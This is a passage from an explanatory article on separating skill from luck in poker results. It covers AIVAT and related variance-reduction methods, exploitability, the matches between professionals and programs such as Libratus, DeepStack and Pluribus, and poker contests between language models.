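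All three studies are consistent with good players winning in the long run. Duersch and colleagues explain that professionals can make a living with such small advantages by playing a very large number of matches, often several at once, and by looking for weak opponents. In two-player poker, the average gap between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations of the ratings, twice the 0.66 in chess. Neither method helps a player in a championship, which is held once a year and assigns seats at random. Outside the championship, a program could play 116,000 hands against chosen opponents, or far fewer if AIVAT were used to subtract estimated luck from the results.

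### What a lost tournament fails to show

If a lab entered a program in the Main Event and it lost, the loss would provide almost no evidence about whether the program was strong. In 2026 a strong player, in the sense used above, had a 99.946% chance of not winning, and an ordinary player had a 99.989% chance. Someone who thought the program equally likely to be strong or ordinary should lower the chance that it is strong from 50% to 49.99%. Halving the odds that it is strong would take about 1,600 lost championships in a row.

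The finishing place adds a little information. Formosa Deportiva's *Serie Mundial de Póker mesa final del evento principal establecida* (2026) reports that Mizrachi, the defending champion, finished 241st that year, ahead of 97% of the field. But going out early is weak evidence of poor play. In *What it's like to run deep in the WSOP Main Event*, the forecaster Nate Silver writes that he had entered six times without winning any money before the run he describes. About 15% of entrants won money in 2026, and at that rate an average player has a 38% chance of winning nothing six times in a row. For a player 12% more likely than average to win money, the skilled group's advantage in 2010, the chance is still 33%.

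## How luck can be taken out of a poker result

Playing more hands removes luck slowly, because it makes no use of what is known about the luck in each hand. A complete record of a hand shows much of that luck, for instance that a player held aces, or that a last card with a 20% chance of coming decided a large pot. A scorer who adjusts for such events needs far fewer hands to detect the same edge.

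### Playing the same cards twice

The simplest adjustment is duplicate play, which bridge clubs also use. Two programs play a series of deals, then clear their memories, swap seats and play the same deals again, so that each gets the cards the other had. Suppose program A holds aces against program B's kings and wins 40 big blinds. In the replay, B holds the aces but wins only 30. A's results, +40 and −30, mostly reflect the cards. Their average, +5, shows that A did better than B with the same pair of hands.

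The saving depends on the correlation r between A's results in the two plays, which is negative if the cards matter:

variance with duplicate play = variance without it × (1 + r)

If the two results of a deal have a correlation of −0.5, duplicate play halves the number of hands needed. A person would remember the cards when replaying a deal, so matches against professionals use two of them in separate rooms. Each professional gets the cards that the program holds in the other room, and the organisers add the two results.

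Duplicate play can't remove all the luck. If A folds early in one play and B stays in with the same cards in the other, the later shared cards affect only one of the results. Good players also choose at random between some actions, because an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern. One copy of a program may therefore bluff with a hand that another copy folds in the replay.

### Averaging over the cards to come

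When two players are all-in with cards still to come, neither has any decisions left, and a scorer who sees both hands can calculate the odds exactly. After the first three shared cards, 45 cards remain unseen, so there are 990 possible pairs for the last two. The scorer counts how many of these pairs each player wins with and credits each player with their average result across all 990 instead of the actual result.

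For example, a player is all-in for 100 chips with an 80% chance of winning:

true value = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60

raw standard deviation = √(0.8 × 40² + 0.2 × 160²) = 80

The result is either +100, which is 40 above the average of +60, or −100, which is 160 below it. Crediting the player with 60 every time removes this variation without changing the average.

The method only removes luck from hands that end this way, and only the luck that comes after the last decision. A player who gets all the chips in with aces against kings is credited as the favourite, even though getting the aces was also luck.

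### Correcting with an imperfect estimate

While players still have decisions to make, nobody can calculate the value of a position exactly, because it depends on what they will do. An estimate can still help. Statisticians call the technique control variates: they measure a second quantity that moves with the result and whose true average they know, and then subtract its deviation from that average. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write it as

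corrected result = v − c × (w − ω)

where v is the actual result, w is the second quantity, ω is its known average and c is a constant. With the best choice of c, the remaining share of the variance is 1 − r², where r is now the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and one of 0.95 leaves about 10%.

In poker, the second quantity is an estimate of what the player's position is worth after a chance event, such as the deal of a shared card. Its average is known because the odds of each card are known. With c set to 1 and one correction for each event, the formula becomes

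corrected result = actual result − sum of (estimated value after the event − expected estimate before it)

Suppose the scorer in the all-in example can't calculate the value of the hand and has only a rough estimator, which gives +80 after a win and −60 after a loss. Before the cards come, its expected value is

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−60) = 52

After a win the estimate has risen by 28, so the scorer subtracts 28 chips of good luck. After a loss it has fallen by 112, so the scorer adds 112 back:

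win: 100 − (80 − 52) = 72

loss: −100 − (−60 − 52) = 12

average: 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 12 = 60

The average is still exactly 60, although the estimator was wrong about both outcomes. The two results are now 60 chips apart instead of 200, and the standard deviation falls from 80 to 24. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the scorer needs about one-eleventh as many.

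A perfect estimator would give a corrected result of 60 every time. An estimator with its values the wrong way round, −80 after a win and +60 after a loss, gives corrected results of 128 and −212. These also average 60, but their standard deviation is 136, so simply counting chips would have been more precise. A bad estimator can increase the number of hands needed for a reliable result, but it can't favour either player.

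### Why the corrections average zero

Suppose an event has several possible outcomes, where outcome a has probability p(a) and the estimator assigns it the value u(a). The expected estimate before the event is the sum of p(a) × u(a). The correction after outcome a is u(a) minus that sum, so the average correction is

Σ p(a) × u(a) − Σ p(a) × u(a) = 0

Each correction averages zero for any values of u, however the players reached the event, so the total correction also averages zero. A player therefore can't get a better score on average by playing to suit the estimator. This requires that the probabilities are right and that the scorer chooses the estimator before seeing the outcome.

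DIVAT, a scoring method from 2006, applied this idea to poker. It estimated what a position would be worth if every player followed a fixed strategy. MIVAT, from 2009, accepts any estimator, including one fitted to records of earlier hands. Kim and Sandholm report that MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to about 62% in two-player limit hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, but only 23% in two-player no-limit. These cuts reduce the number of hands needed by a factor of seven in limit and 1.7 in no-limit.

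### Cards the program could have held

DIVAT and MIVAT correct for the luck of the deal. Another method, called imaginary observations, relies on the opponent not seeing the program's cards. The opponent would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with different cards. A scorer who knows the program's strategy can therefore average the results over every hand the program could have held.

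Suppose the program bets on the last round, the opponent calls with a middling pair, and each has put in 100 chips. The program's strategy bets here with six strong card combinations, all of which beat the pair. It also bets half the time with six worthless ones. The worthless hands count half, so the weights are six to three:

credited result = 6/9 × 100 − 3/9 × 100 = +33

The program gets +33 whether it had a strong hand or was bluffing. The scorer doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy, because the opponent's chance of calling is the same whichever hand the program holds and cancels out.

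According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the method can also cover actions that would have ended the hand, such as folding when the program actually called. It doesn't reduce the luck of the shared cards or of random choices between actions that keep the hand going.

### AIVAT step by step

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) combines these methods and also corrects for the program's own random choices. If a strategy raises 30% of the time and calls 70% of the time in some position, a scorer who knows those probabilities can treat the choice like the deal of a card and count a raise that happens to come at a good moment as luck.

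The scorer goes through the hand and notes the estimate before and after each event whose probabilities are known. This invented hand, in which the program won 25 chips, leaves out the averaging over hidden cards for simplicity:

| Event | Expected estimate before | Estimate after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| First three shared cards | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| Program raises instead of calling | 0 | +1 | +1 |
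| Last shared card | +5 | +20 | +15 |

The luck adds up to 14 chips, so the corrected result is 25 − 14 = 11. The changes in the estimate between one row and the next also add up to 11. For example, the estimate rose from +2 after the private cards to +3 just before the first shared cards, because what the opponent did in between helped the program. AIVAT doesn't correct for these changes, since the scorer doesn't know the probabilities of the opponent's actions. The changes include the effects of the opponent's mistakes, which the scorer wants to measure, but also those of the opponent's random choices and any errors in the estimates.

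In the full method, the scorer replaces the final 25 chips with the average result over all the cards the program could have held, as in imaginary observations. Each correction is also an average over the cards still possible at that point, weighted by how likely the program was to have played them that way.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports these components for language models that each played 5,000 hands against a strong poker program. The program's strategy supplied the known probabilities. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over the cards its opponent could have held reduced this to 5.5. The corrections then subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the opponent's choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4, which left a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

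### How many hands AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program, so the true average was zero. Each player started every hand with 100 big blinds, or 200 chips. The last column follows from the standard deviations:

| Method | Standard deviation, chips per hand | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
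|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to less than a third of its original value, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. In a second test, against a much stronger program, it again reduced the number of hands needed about tenfold. At these standard deviations, a professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands reaches two standard errors after about 26,000 hands with AIVAT, compared with 270,000 without it.

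The estimator in these tests was crude because it came from a simplified version of hold'em that didn't distinguish most card situations. Burch and colleagues also tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a tiny research game with one private card each and one shared card, where they could calculate nearly exact values. When both players followed the equilibrium strategy behind those values, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation while using only one player's strategy. When one player instead called or raised at random, the values no longer fitted the game, and AIVAT removed between 48% and 75%. Using both strategies in that match worked slightly worse than using only the equilibrium player's, so more information doesn't always help if the estimates are poor.

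The tenfold saving was therefore found for one estimator in one version of the game. In an appendix to *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) state that the AIVAT scoring in GTO Wizard's benchmark reduces variance about thirtyfold, so that 5,000 hands give as precise a result as about 150,000 hands scored without it. They give no data for this figure, and Provost and colleagues, who built the benchmark, claim only the usual tenfold reduction.

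A thirtyfold reduction in the number of hands needed is still plausible. The benchmark's seven best language models have standard errors of 2.3 to 5.1 bb/100 over 5,000 hands, which implies corrected standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.6 bb per hand. If their raw results had a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, as in Burch and colleagues' test, the reduction was between 13-fold and 64-fold. The raw standard deviation was probably larger, because players in the benchmark start with twice as many big blinds. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) measured the ratio directly in 15 runs of two-player no-limit hold'em, also with 200 big blinds, and found a median of 54 and a range of 24 to 86. A better estimator and deeper stacks could both explain why these ratios are higher than ten.

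A lower variance doesn't always shorten a match by the same factor. *AV-AIVAT* also tested rules for stopping as soon as the average is precise enough. AIVAT reached a precision of 1 bb per hand 74 times sooner than raw chips with an approximate rule, but only 1.4 times sooner with a stricter one. Strict rules of this kind have to allow for the largest swing a single hand could produce, which a lower variance does not reduce.

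### When the estimator is chosen too late

In the all-in example, the player won 100 chips and the corrected result was 72. For any estimator, the corrected result of a win is

100 − 0.2 × (estimate after a win − estimate after a loss)

A scorer who already knows that the player won can choose an estimator that values the win 1,000 chips above the loss, which changes the result to −100. An estimator that values the win 500 chips below the loss changes the same result to +200. Either estimator would still average 60 over many hands if the scorer had fixed it in advance, but a scorer who chooses one after seeing the cards can reach any conclusion.

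Kim and Sandholm showed this on 10,000 real hands from a 2019 experiment with Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em. They first tuned an estimator to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. It showed all 14 players, Pluribus and 13 professionals, winning about 200 bb/100 each, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They then tuned a separate estimator for each player and "proved" both that everyone had won and that everyone had lost, each with less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of error. They know of no published result that went wrong this way, and they consider the original analysis of Pluribus correct. The problem can be avoided by choosing the estimator before the match and, ideally, publishing it.

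Their paper also proposes a way to further reduce the number of hands needed. Estimators are more reliable in some positions than in others, so the scorer gives less weight to hands where the estimate is uncertain. On the Pluribus data, this reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, which corresponds to needing 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But the 9.9 is from their own estimator before weighting, which did worse than raw chip counts because they had trained it on very little data. Raw chip counts had a standard error of 8.8, so weighting needs about 27% fewer hands than they do. Weighting can also introduce a bias if the uncertain hands differ systematically in value from the others, though the paper estimates this bias at only about 0.3 bb/100.

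Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. The original researchers had it, and their AIVAT analysis of the same hands had a standard error of 2.5 bb/100. Most of AIVAT's advantage therefore depends on having a program whose exact action probabilities are recorded, and no human player can provide these. Scoring also requires players' folded cards, which normally stay secret in a championship.

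### Exploitability

Even a win rate corrected for luck only measures how a program did against the opponents it played. Exploitability is the amount that a perfect opponent would win on average against a given strategy. It doesn't depend on which opponents the program has played, and calculating it doesn't require a match.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The best reply is always paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors:

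0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

The strategy's exploitability is 0.25 points per game. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply then averages zero points.

The calculation for poker works backwards from the end of the hand. At each of the opponent's decisions, it lists the cards the program could hold and weights them by how often the program's strategy would have led to this point with those cards. It then selects the one action with the best average result for the opponent across all of them, since the opponent can't see which cards the program holds. The result has no standard error because the calculation averages over every possible deal.

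In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A player who uses one and takes both seats equally often can't lose on average to any opponent (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues came very close to this in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. With fixed bet sizes, the two-player game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, which is just small enough for a large computer cluster to handle. Their program played against itself repeatedly. At each decision point, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it shifted its play towards the alternatives with the best totals. Its exploitability fell to just under 0.001 bb per hand, or 0.1 bb/100.

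They called the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to detect the remaining flaw. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years plays about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of about 5 bb per hand in the limit game, the standard error is

5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 bb per hand

Even a perfect opponent, winning 0.001 big blinds per hand, would end that lifetime of play only about one and a half standard errors ahead. The calculation can therefore show that a program plays this well when no championship could.

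No-limit hold'em is far larger. Li and colleagues put the two-player game at more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions. Nobody can search them all for the perfect reply, so researchers instead test the program against opponents that search part of the game for good replies. If such an opponent wins 20 bb/100, the program's exploitability is at least 20 bb/100. If it wins nothing, the program may still have weaknesses that the search missed.

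### Mistakes that an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish

Many researchers measure a no-limit program by its win rate against a near-equilibrium player. This detects what Provost and colleagues call value errors, which lose chips even against an equilibrium opponent, but it completely misses frequency errors, in which the program overuses an action that an equilibrium player would sometimes take.

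The only errors possible in rock-paper-scissors are frequency errors, which means choosing an option too often or too rarely. Against an opponent who chooses each option a third of the time, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average, as a perfect player would. But always choosing rock is as exploitable as possible, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every game.

Poker has both kinds. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and an equilibrium player bets another 100 on the last round, bluffing one time in three. An opponent whose hand beats only the bluffs wins 200 chips by calling a bluff and loses 100 by calling a strong hand:

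1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0

Calling and folding are worth the same against the equilibrium player, so an opponent who always folds such hands loses nothing by it. But a player who noticed the habit could bluff and win the pot every time the opponent held such a hand. Folding the best possible hand, by contrast, is a value error, because it gives up chips against any opponent. AIVAT can't detect the folding habit, because it measures the average result more precisely, and that average is the same whether the opponent calls or folds.

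Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects only value errors, because its program doesn't adapt to opponents. They found that language models vary their play too little from one occasion to the next, and they suspect a good player could exploit this far more than the models' scores reflect.

Low exploitability does not guarantee large winnings from weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock, even though always choosing paper would win every game. In a championship with many amateurs, a program that looked for such habits might win more than an equilibrium player, but it would risk becoming exploitable itself.

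The guarantee behind an equilibrium strategy also applies only to two players. At a table of nine, a player who follows an equilibrium can still lose because of the other players' combined choices, so zero exploitability is no longer a clear target. AIVAT's corrections average zero with any number of players. In principle they would also work for a whole tournament, if the result were prize money and an estimator gave the value of each stack in prizes. But the other players' decisions would still add noise to the result of a single tournament, which has only a few thousand hands.

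## Poker programs against professional players

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers organised four series of matches between no-limit hold'em programs and professionals. All were cash games in which every player began each hand with a fresh stack of the same size, so no hand could affect the next one.

Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico, which lost in 2015, and Libratus, which won in January 2017. A team based mostly at the University of Alberta built DeepStack, which won in late 2016. Pluribus, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, won at six-player tables in 2019. Each program's developers reported its results: Claudico's in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), DeepStack's in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), Libratus's in Brown and Sandholm (2017), and Pluribus's in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*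 (Brown and Sandholm).

| Match | Professionals | Hands | Luck control | Program's result, bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 4 | 80,000 | duplicate deals | −9.2 | about 5 |
| DeepStack | 33 | 44,852 | AIVAT | +48.6 | 2.0 |
| Libratus | 4 | 120,000 | not stated | +14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus, one copy against five professionals | 13 in rotation | 10,000 | AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |
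| Pluribus, five copies against one professional | 2 | 10,000 | AIVAT | +3.2 | 1.5 |

The papers on Claudico and Libratus give significance levels instead of standard errors, so the values for these two follow from the levels.

### How the programs choose their moves

All four programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation, the form of self-play that Bowling, Burch and colleagues used on limit hold'em. The program keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, and commonly chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If calling has a total of 30, raising 10 and folding −5, the program calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. In a two-player game, the average of the strategies it uses during self-play approaches an equilibrium.

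No-limit hold'em is too large to solve in full, so Claudico's developers solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes. Solving it took several months on a supercomputer. During the match, Claudico looked up its moves in this solution and replaced any bet size it lacked with a nearby one. For example, if an opponent bet 100 into a pot of 500 and the nearest available sizes were zero and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as zero one time in six and as a quarter of the pot otherwise. It solved the rest of the hand afresh, using the correct pot, only in the last betting round.

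Each time DeepStack has to act, it solves a small part of the game, starting from the exact bets and shared cards on the table. For this it tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The calculation usually stops at the end of the betting round, where a neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimates what every hand is worth. DeepStack then discards the strategy and solves again at its next decision, so it has no stored strategy for the whole game. Each solution took less than five seconds on one graphics card.

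Libratus played the first two betting rounds from a stored strategy called the blueprint. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand in real time, taking into account the opponent's exact bet. The new solution had to leave the opponent roughly no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent held. Every night, Libratus also computed responses to up to three bet sizes that its opponents had often used and the blueprint lacked. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, the blueprint alone lost 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval ±1.5), while Libratus with real-time solving won 6.3 (±2.8).

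With six players, solving to the end of the hand takes too long. Pluribus follows a blueprint in the first betting round and afterwards searches a limited distance ahead. At the edge of the search, it assumes each player can choose among four strategies, which are the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy scores badly in this search because one of the four can exploit it. Pluribus calculates what to do with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has, so its bets reveal little about its cards. The blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus, so the step from two players to six didn't come from more hardware.

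The matches therefore tested how well a program can choose and mix its actions when cards are hidden, not whether it can read people or take advantage of their habits. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, and Libratus used its opponents' bets mainly to find gaps in its own strategy.

### Was Claudico's loss a tie?

Claudico's opponents, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, were among the best in the world at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each played 20,000 hands over two weeks in a Pittsburgh casino. They shared $100,000. Each received at least $10,000, and the top three split the other $60,000 in proportion to how far they finished ahead of the fourth.

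The humans won 732,713 chips, or 9.16 bb/100. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, calls this a relatively decisive win, significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%. Some have called the match a statistical tie because it missed the 95% level. Schmid, who worked on DeepStack, describes the result as "on the very edge of the statistical test". Moravčík and colleagues quote a poker news site that called it a "huge margin of victory".

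The best estimate of the humans' edge is 9 bb/100, nearly twice what a strong professional usually wins. The standard error is about 5 bb/100, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 19. These data don't support calling the match a tie, which would mean that the two sides were about equally good. If the test was two-sided, someone with no opinion beforehand should have been at least 95% sure afterward that the humans were better.

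By the same standard, some human victories would count as ties. Ganzfried mentions that Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, by 13.87 bb/100 over 15,000 hands. If their results had a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, as in Burch and colleagues' test, that win was only 1.3 standard errors above zero.

A better objection to the result is that Claudico's developers changed it during the match. They noticed that it was making very large bluffs with unsuitable cards, so they removed its largest bets. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' analysis, those bets had been making money.

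The players also found a real weakness in the way Claudico rounded bets. In one hand, it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was following a strategy meant for about 7,000, because it had rounded an opponent's raise down. It folded an ace and a four against a pair of nines, although it had about a 33% chance of winning and calling would have been worthwhile at 25%. Polk considered the rounding Claudico's biggest weakness, and a player who knows about it can exploit it by betting unusual amounts.

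### Why DeepStack and Pluribus needed fewer hands

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days. DeepStack played only 44,852, and Pluribus only 10,000 in each of its experiments, mainly because their developers used AIVAT to subtract luck. Counting chips, DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with a 95% interval of ±22.0. AIVAT gave 48.6 ± 4.0. Narrowing the interval 5.5 times by chip counting alone would take 5.5² times as many hands, so the AIVAT result was as precise as chip counting over about 1.4 million hands. For Pluribus, AIVAT reduced the standard error from 8.8 to 2.5 bb/100, which made the result of its 10,000 hands against five professionals as precise as chip counting over about 124,000 hands, slightly more than Libratus played.

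DeepStack's edge was also 3.3 times as large as Libratus's, so detecting it takes only about one-eleventh as many hands, even without AIVAT.

Brown and Sandholm do not mention any control for luck in the main text of their paper on Libratus. But the significance level they report implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. That is close to the figure for Claudico's match, which used duplicate deals, and well below the 24 big blinds of DeepStack's uncorrected results, so the organisers may have used duplicate deals again.

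AIVAT matters most when it changes who comes out ahead. Martin Sturc, the most successful of DeepStack's opponents, won 51.5 bb/100 in chips over 3,000 hands. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of him by 7.0 ± 11.9 bb/100, so most of his winnings were luck, and he may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the program. Kim and Sandholm point out that Pluribus lost chips in its match against five professionals and was ahead only after the AIVAT correction.

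Facebook announced this result as a "decisive margin of victory", but the 95% interval runs from about zero to 10 bb/100. The paper gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.028, which is the probability that a program with no edge would do at least this well. Counting equally large losses as well doubles it to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Claudico's loss also narrowly missed that threshold if its test was two-sided, so calling that match a tie means calling this one a tie too.

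A second experiment strengthens the evidence for Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which could not collude because none of them knew who its opponents were. Elias lost 4.0 bb/100 and Ferguson 2.5, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.0. When the p-values from both experiments are combined using Fisher's method, the chance that a program without an edge would do this well is about 1 in 300.

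### Did the professionals have a fair chance?

DeepStack won at more than three times Libratus's rate, but this doesn't show that it was the better program. DeepStack's 33 opponents, whom the International Federation of Poker helped recruit from 17 countries, only had to describe themselves as professionals. Brown and Sandholm object that these players weren't specialists in the two-player game. Each agreed to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, and there were only three prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. A player who fell behind had no financial reason to continue, and 22 of the 33 stopped early.

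The 11 players who finished lost 39.4 bb/100 on average. The published results for individual players imply that the other 22 together lost about 74 bb/100, almost the 75 that a player loses by folding every hand. A professional who is trying should do much better, so the 11,852 hands those 22 played are poor evidence of DeepStack's strength. The finishers' results are better evidence, and DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by statistically significant margins.

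Libratus faced harder opponents. Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay all specialized in the two-player game and played for $200,000, and each of them lost. Twenty months earlier, Kim and Les had been on the team that beat Claudico by 9 bb/100. Their two teammates were different then, so the comparison isn't exact, but a swing of 24 bb/100 is hard to explain by the change of players.

The payment scheme was similar to Claudico's, with $20,000 guaranteed to each player and the rest depending on how far they finished ahead of the last-place player. It rewarded effort, but that player lost nothing by falling further behind and so had a reason to gamble. The Pluribus experiment avoided this. Its professionals didn't know each other's scores and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their AIVAT results, which gambling would not improve.

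Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus had a lower win rate than Libratus or DeepStack. The difference is weak evidence of which program is stronger, since win rates depend on the opponents and the number of players at the table.

Short matches also give professionals little time to find a program's mistakes and work out how to exploit them. Libratus's opponents had 30,000 hands each, while the 13 professionals in the Pluribus experiment averaged about 3,800. Brown and Sandholm argue that Pluribus's steady results over 12 days suggest that nobody found a weakness. But with 5,000 hands in each half of the match, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 5 bb/100, as large as the program's edge, so its opponents could have learned a good deal without a visible change in the results.

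Players who know they face a machine can test it with strange bets, as Claudico's opponents did, without worrying that it will become tired or angry. They may also play more carelessly than they would for their own money. The testing partly helped Libratus, which repaired overnight the gaps that the humans had found.

Opponents' lack of time to learn a program's weaknesses matters less in a championship. Players change tables and are eliminated, so most opponents would play at most a few hundred hands against a program. A weakness that takes 10,000 hands to discover would do the program little harm, unless somebody had studied it beforehand.

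### From cash games to a championship

None of these matches was a tournament, although Fortune (2019) called six-player poker a "tournament version" of the game. The Main Event has rising blinds, elimination, mostly nine-seat tables and prizes that depend on finishing place.

One reason to count the milestone as met is that Pluribus faced much stronger players than the average Main Event entrant. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias held the record for titles on the World Poker Tour, a rival series of tournaments, and Ferguson had won six World Series events. Everyone who played Pluribus had won more than $1 million at poker. Tournament hands also have the same cards and betting rounds as cash-game hands, and good play is nearly the same in both during the early days of a tournament, when stacks are deep.

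Nobody measured how Pluribus plays under the conditions that distinguish a tournament. It began every hand with 100 big blinds. In the 2026 Main Event, the average stack was about 75 big blinds on Day 2 and about 40 when nine players were left, and many players had far less. A strategy computed for 100 big blinds can be badly wrong with 15. Going from six players to nine also makes the search larger, and Pluribus has no guarantee of good play even with six.

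Elimination changes which risks are worth taking. In the simplified tournament of double-or-nothing contests, suppose the player with a 56.5% chance of winning each contest can go all-in immediately with a 53% chance of winning. In a cash game, this is a good bet, because a player who loses can buy more chips. In the tournament, taking it replaces a 56.5% chance of doubling with a 53% chance and lowers the probability of winning the title by about 6%. A program that maximises chips would keep accepting such bets.

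The payouts have a similar effect. Suppose three players have equal stacks and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20, so that each player can expect $33.33. If one doubles up by eliminating another, the winner has two thirds of the chips and, between equally good players, a two-thirds chance of first place:

value after doubling = 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = $43.33

value after losing = $20

An all-in is worth taking only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

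p × 43.33 + (1 − p) × 20 > 33.33

p > 57%

A cash-game program would go all-in with a 52% chance of winning the hand and lose prize money on average. However, the survey's milestone is to win the championship, and the same all-in raises the chance of the title from 33.3% to 0.52 × 2/3 = 34.7%. The payouts therefore matter less for this milestone than the other differences, though they would still change how the opponents play.

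Most of these differences look like engineering work rather than open problems. The survey gives a lab a year to adapt its program, and a blueprint for six players cost $144. At that rate, fifty blueprints for different stack sizes would cost about $7,200. The program would also need blueprints for nine players, which would cost more, and a rule for valuing chips by the chance of winning the title or by prizes, but a well-funded lab could do both.

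If the milestone requires a program to match the professionals who regularly contend, it was therefore probably feasible by 2019, as Levermore judged. This conclusion is inferred from cash games rather than measured. The evidence is too weak to support it on the strictest reading, which requires the program to be better than everyone else in the field. The Pluribus paper could not determine the individual professionals' win rates with any confidence, so one of them may have been as good as the program.

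GTO Wizard AI has the best-documented claim to be the strongest no-limit program today. Its developer, a company that sells poker training software, uses it as the opponent in its benchmark. The program learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and computes its strategies in real time. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, base the claim on a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Slumbot had won the last annual competition for poker programs, in 2018. The margin is large, but Slumbot relies on a precomputed, simplified version of the game, as Claudico mostly did, and beating it doesn't establish how GTO Wizard AI would do against Libratus or Pluribus.

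The company says its program can also play with more than two players, varying stacks and tournament rules. None of the four earlier programs faced varying stacks or tournament rules in its matches against professionals. The benchmark paper's results come only from two-player games in which both stacks return to 200 big blinds before every hand, so they don't test any of these abilities.

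## Poker contests between language models

Researchers designed Libratus and Pluribus only to play poker. A large language model reads a text description of the hand and writes back an action, relying on what it learned about poker in training. Since 2025, companies, academics and hobbyists have had these language models play each other or a strong poker program. The contests differ greatly in how well they control for luck, opponents and outside help, and the same model can appear strong in one and very weak in another.

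### Nine models at a cash table

In late October 2025, nine models played one another for five days on a website called PokerBattle.ai. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* calls it a tournament, but it was a cash game with blinds of $10 and $20. Each model had a bankroll of $100,000 in play money and bought in for 100 big blinds at each of four nine-seat tables. OpenAI's o3 won the most. SweetSoftPillow, in *AI Poker Tournament Results*, gives the final leaderboard, with 3,799 hands for each player, so o3's win rate was

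$36,691 / $20 / 3,799 × 100 = 48.3 bb/100

| Model | Winnings | bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $36,691 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | 44.3 |
| Grok | $28,796 | 37.9 |

With a standard deviation of 10 bb per hand, each of these rates has a standard error of 16 bb/100, and the gap between two players has a standard error of about 23 bb/100. First and third place were only 10 bb/100 apart, less than half a standard error. Someone with no prior opinion should still give Grok about a one-in-three chance of being the better player. The models would have had to play about 74,000 hands, nearly 20 times as many as they did, for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

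The true standard deviation was probably larger, because the models tended to play big pots. In one hand, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds with a pair of queens while o3 held aces. The difference between o3 and Grok after five days was smaller than that, at 395 big blinds.

Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* summarises an analysis of the records by Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab. Livschitz considers 3,800 hands too few to settle who plays best, but the organisers also recorded the models' stated reasons for every decision, which are more informative than the winnings. Before the shared cards appeared, the better models played much like regular online players. Afterwards, they sometimes misread their own hand or the board and confidently raised because of the mistake, and many apparent bluffs were actually misread hands.

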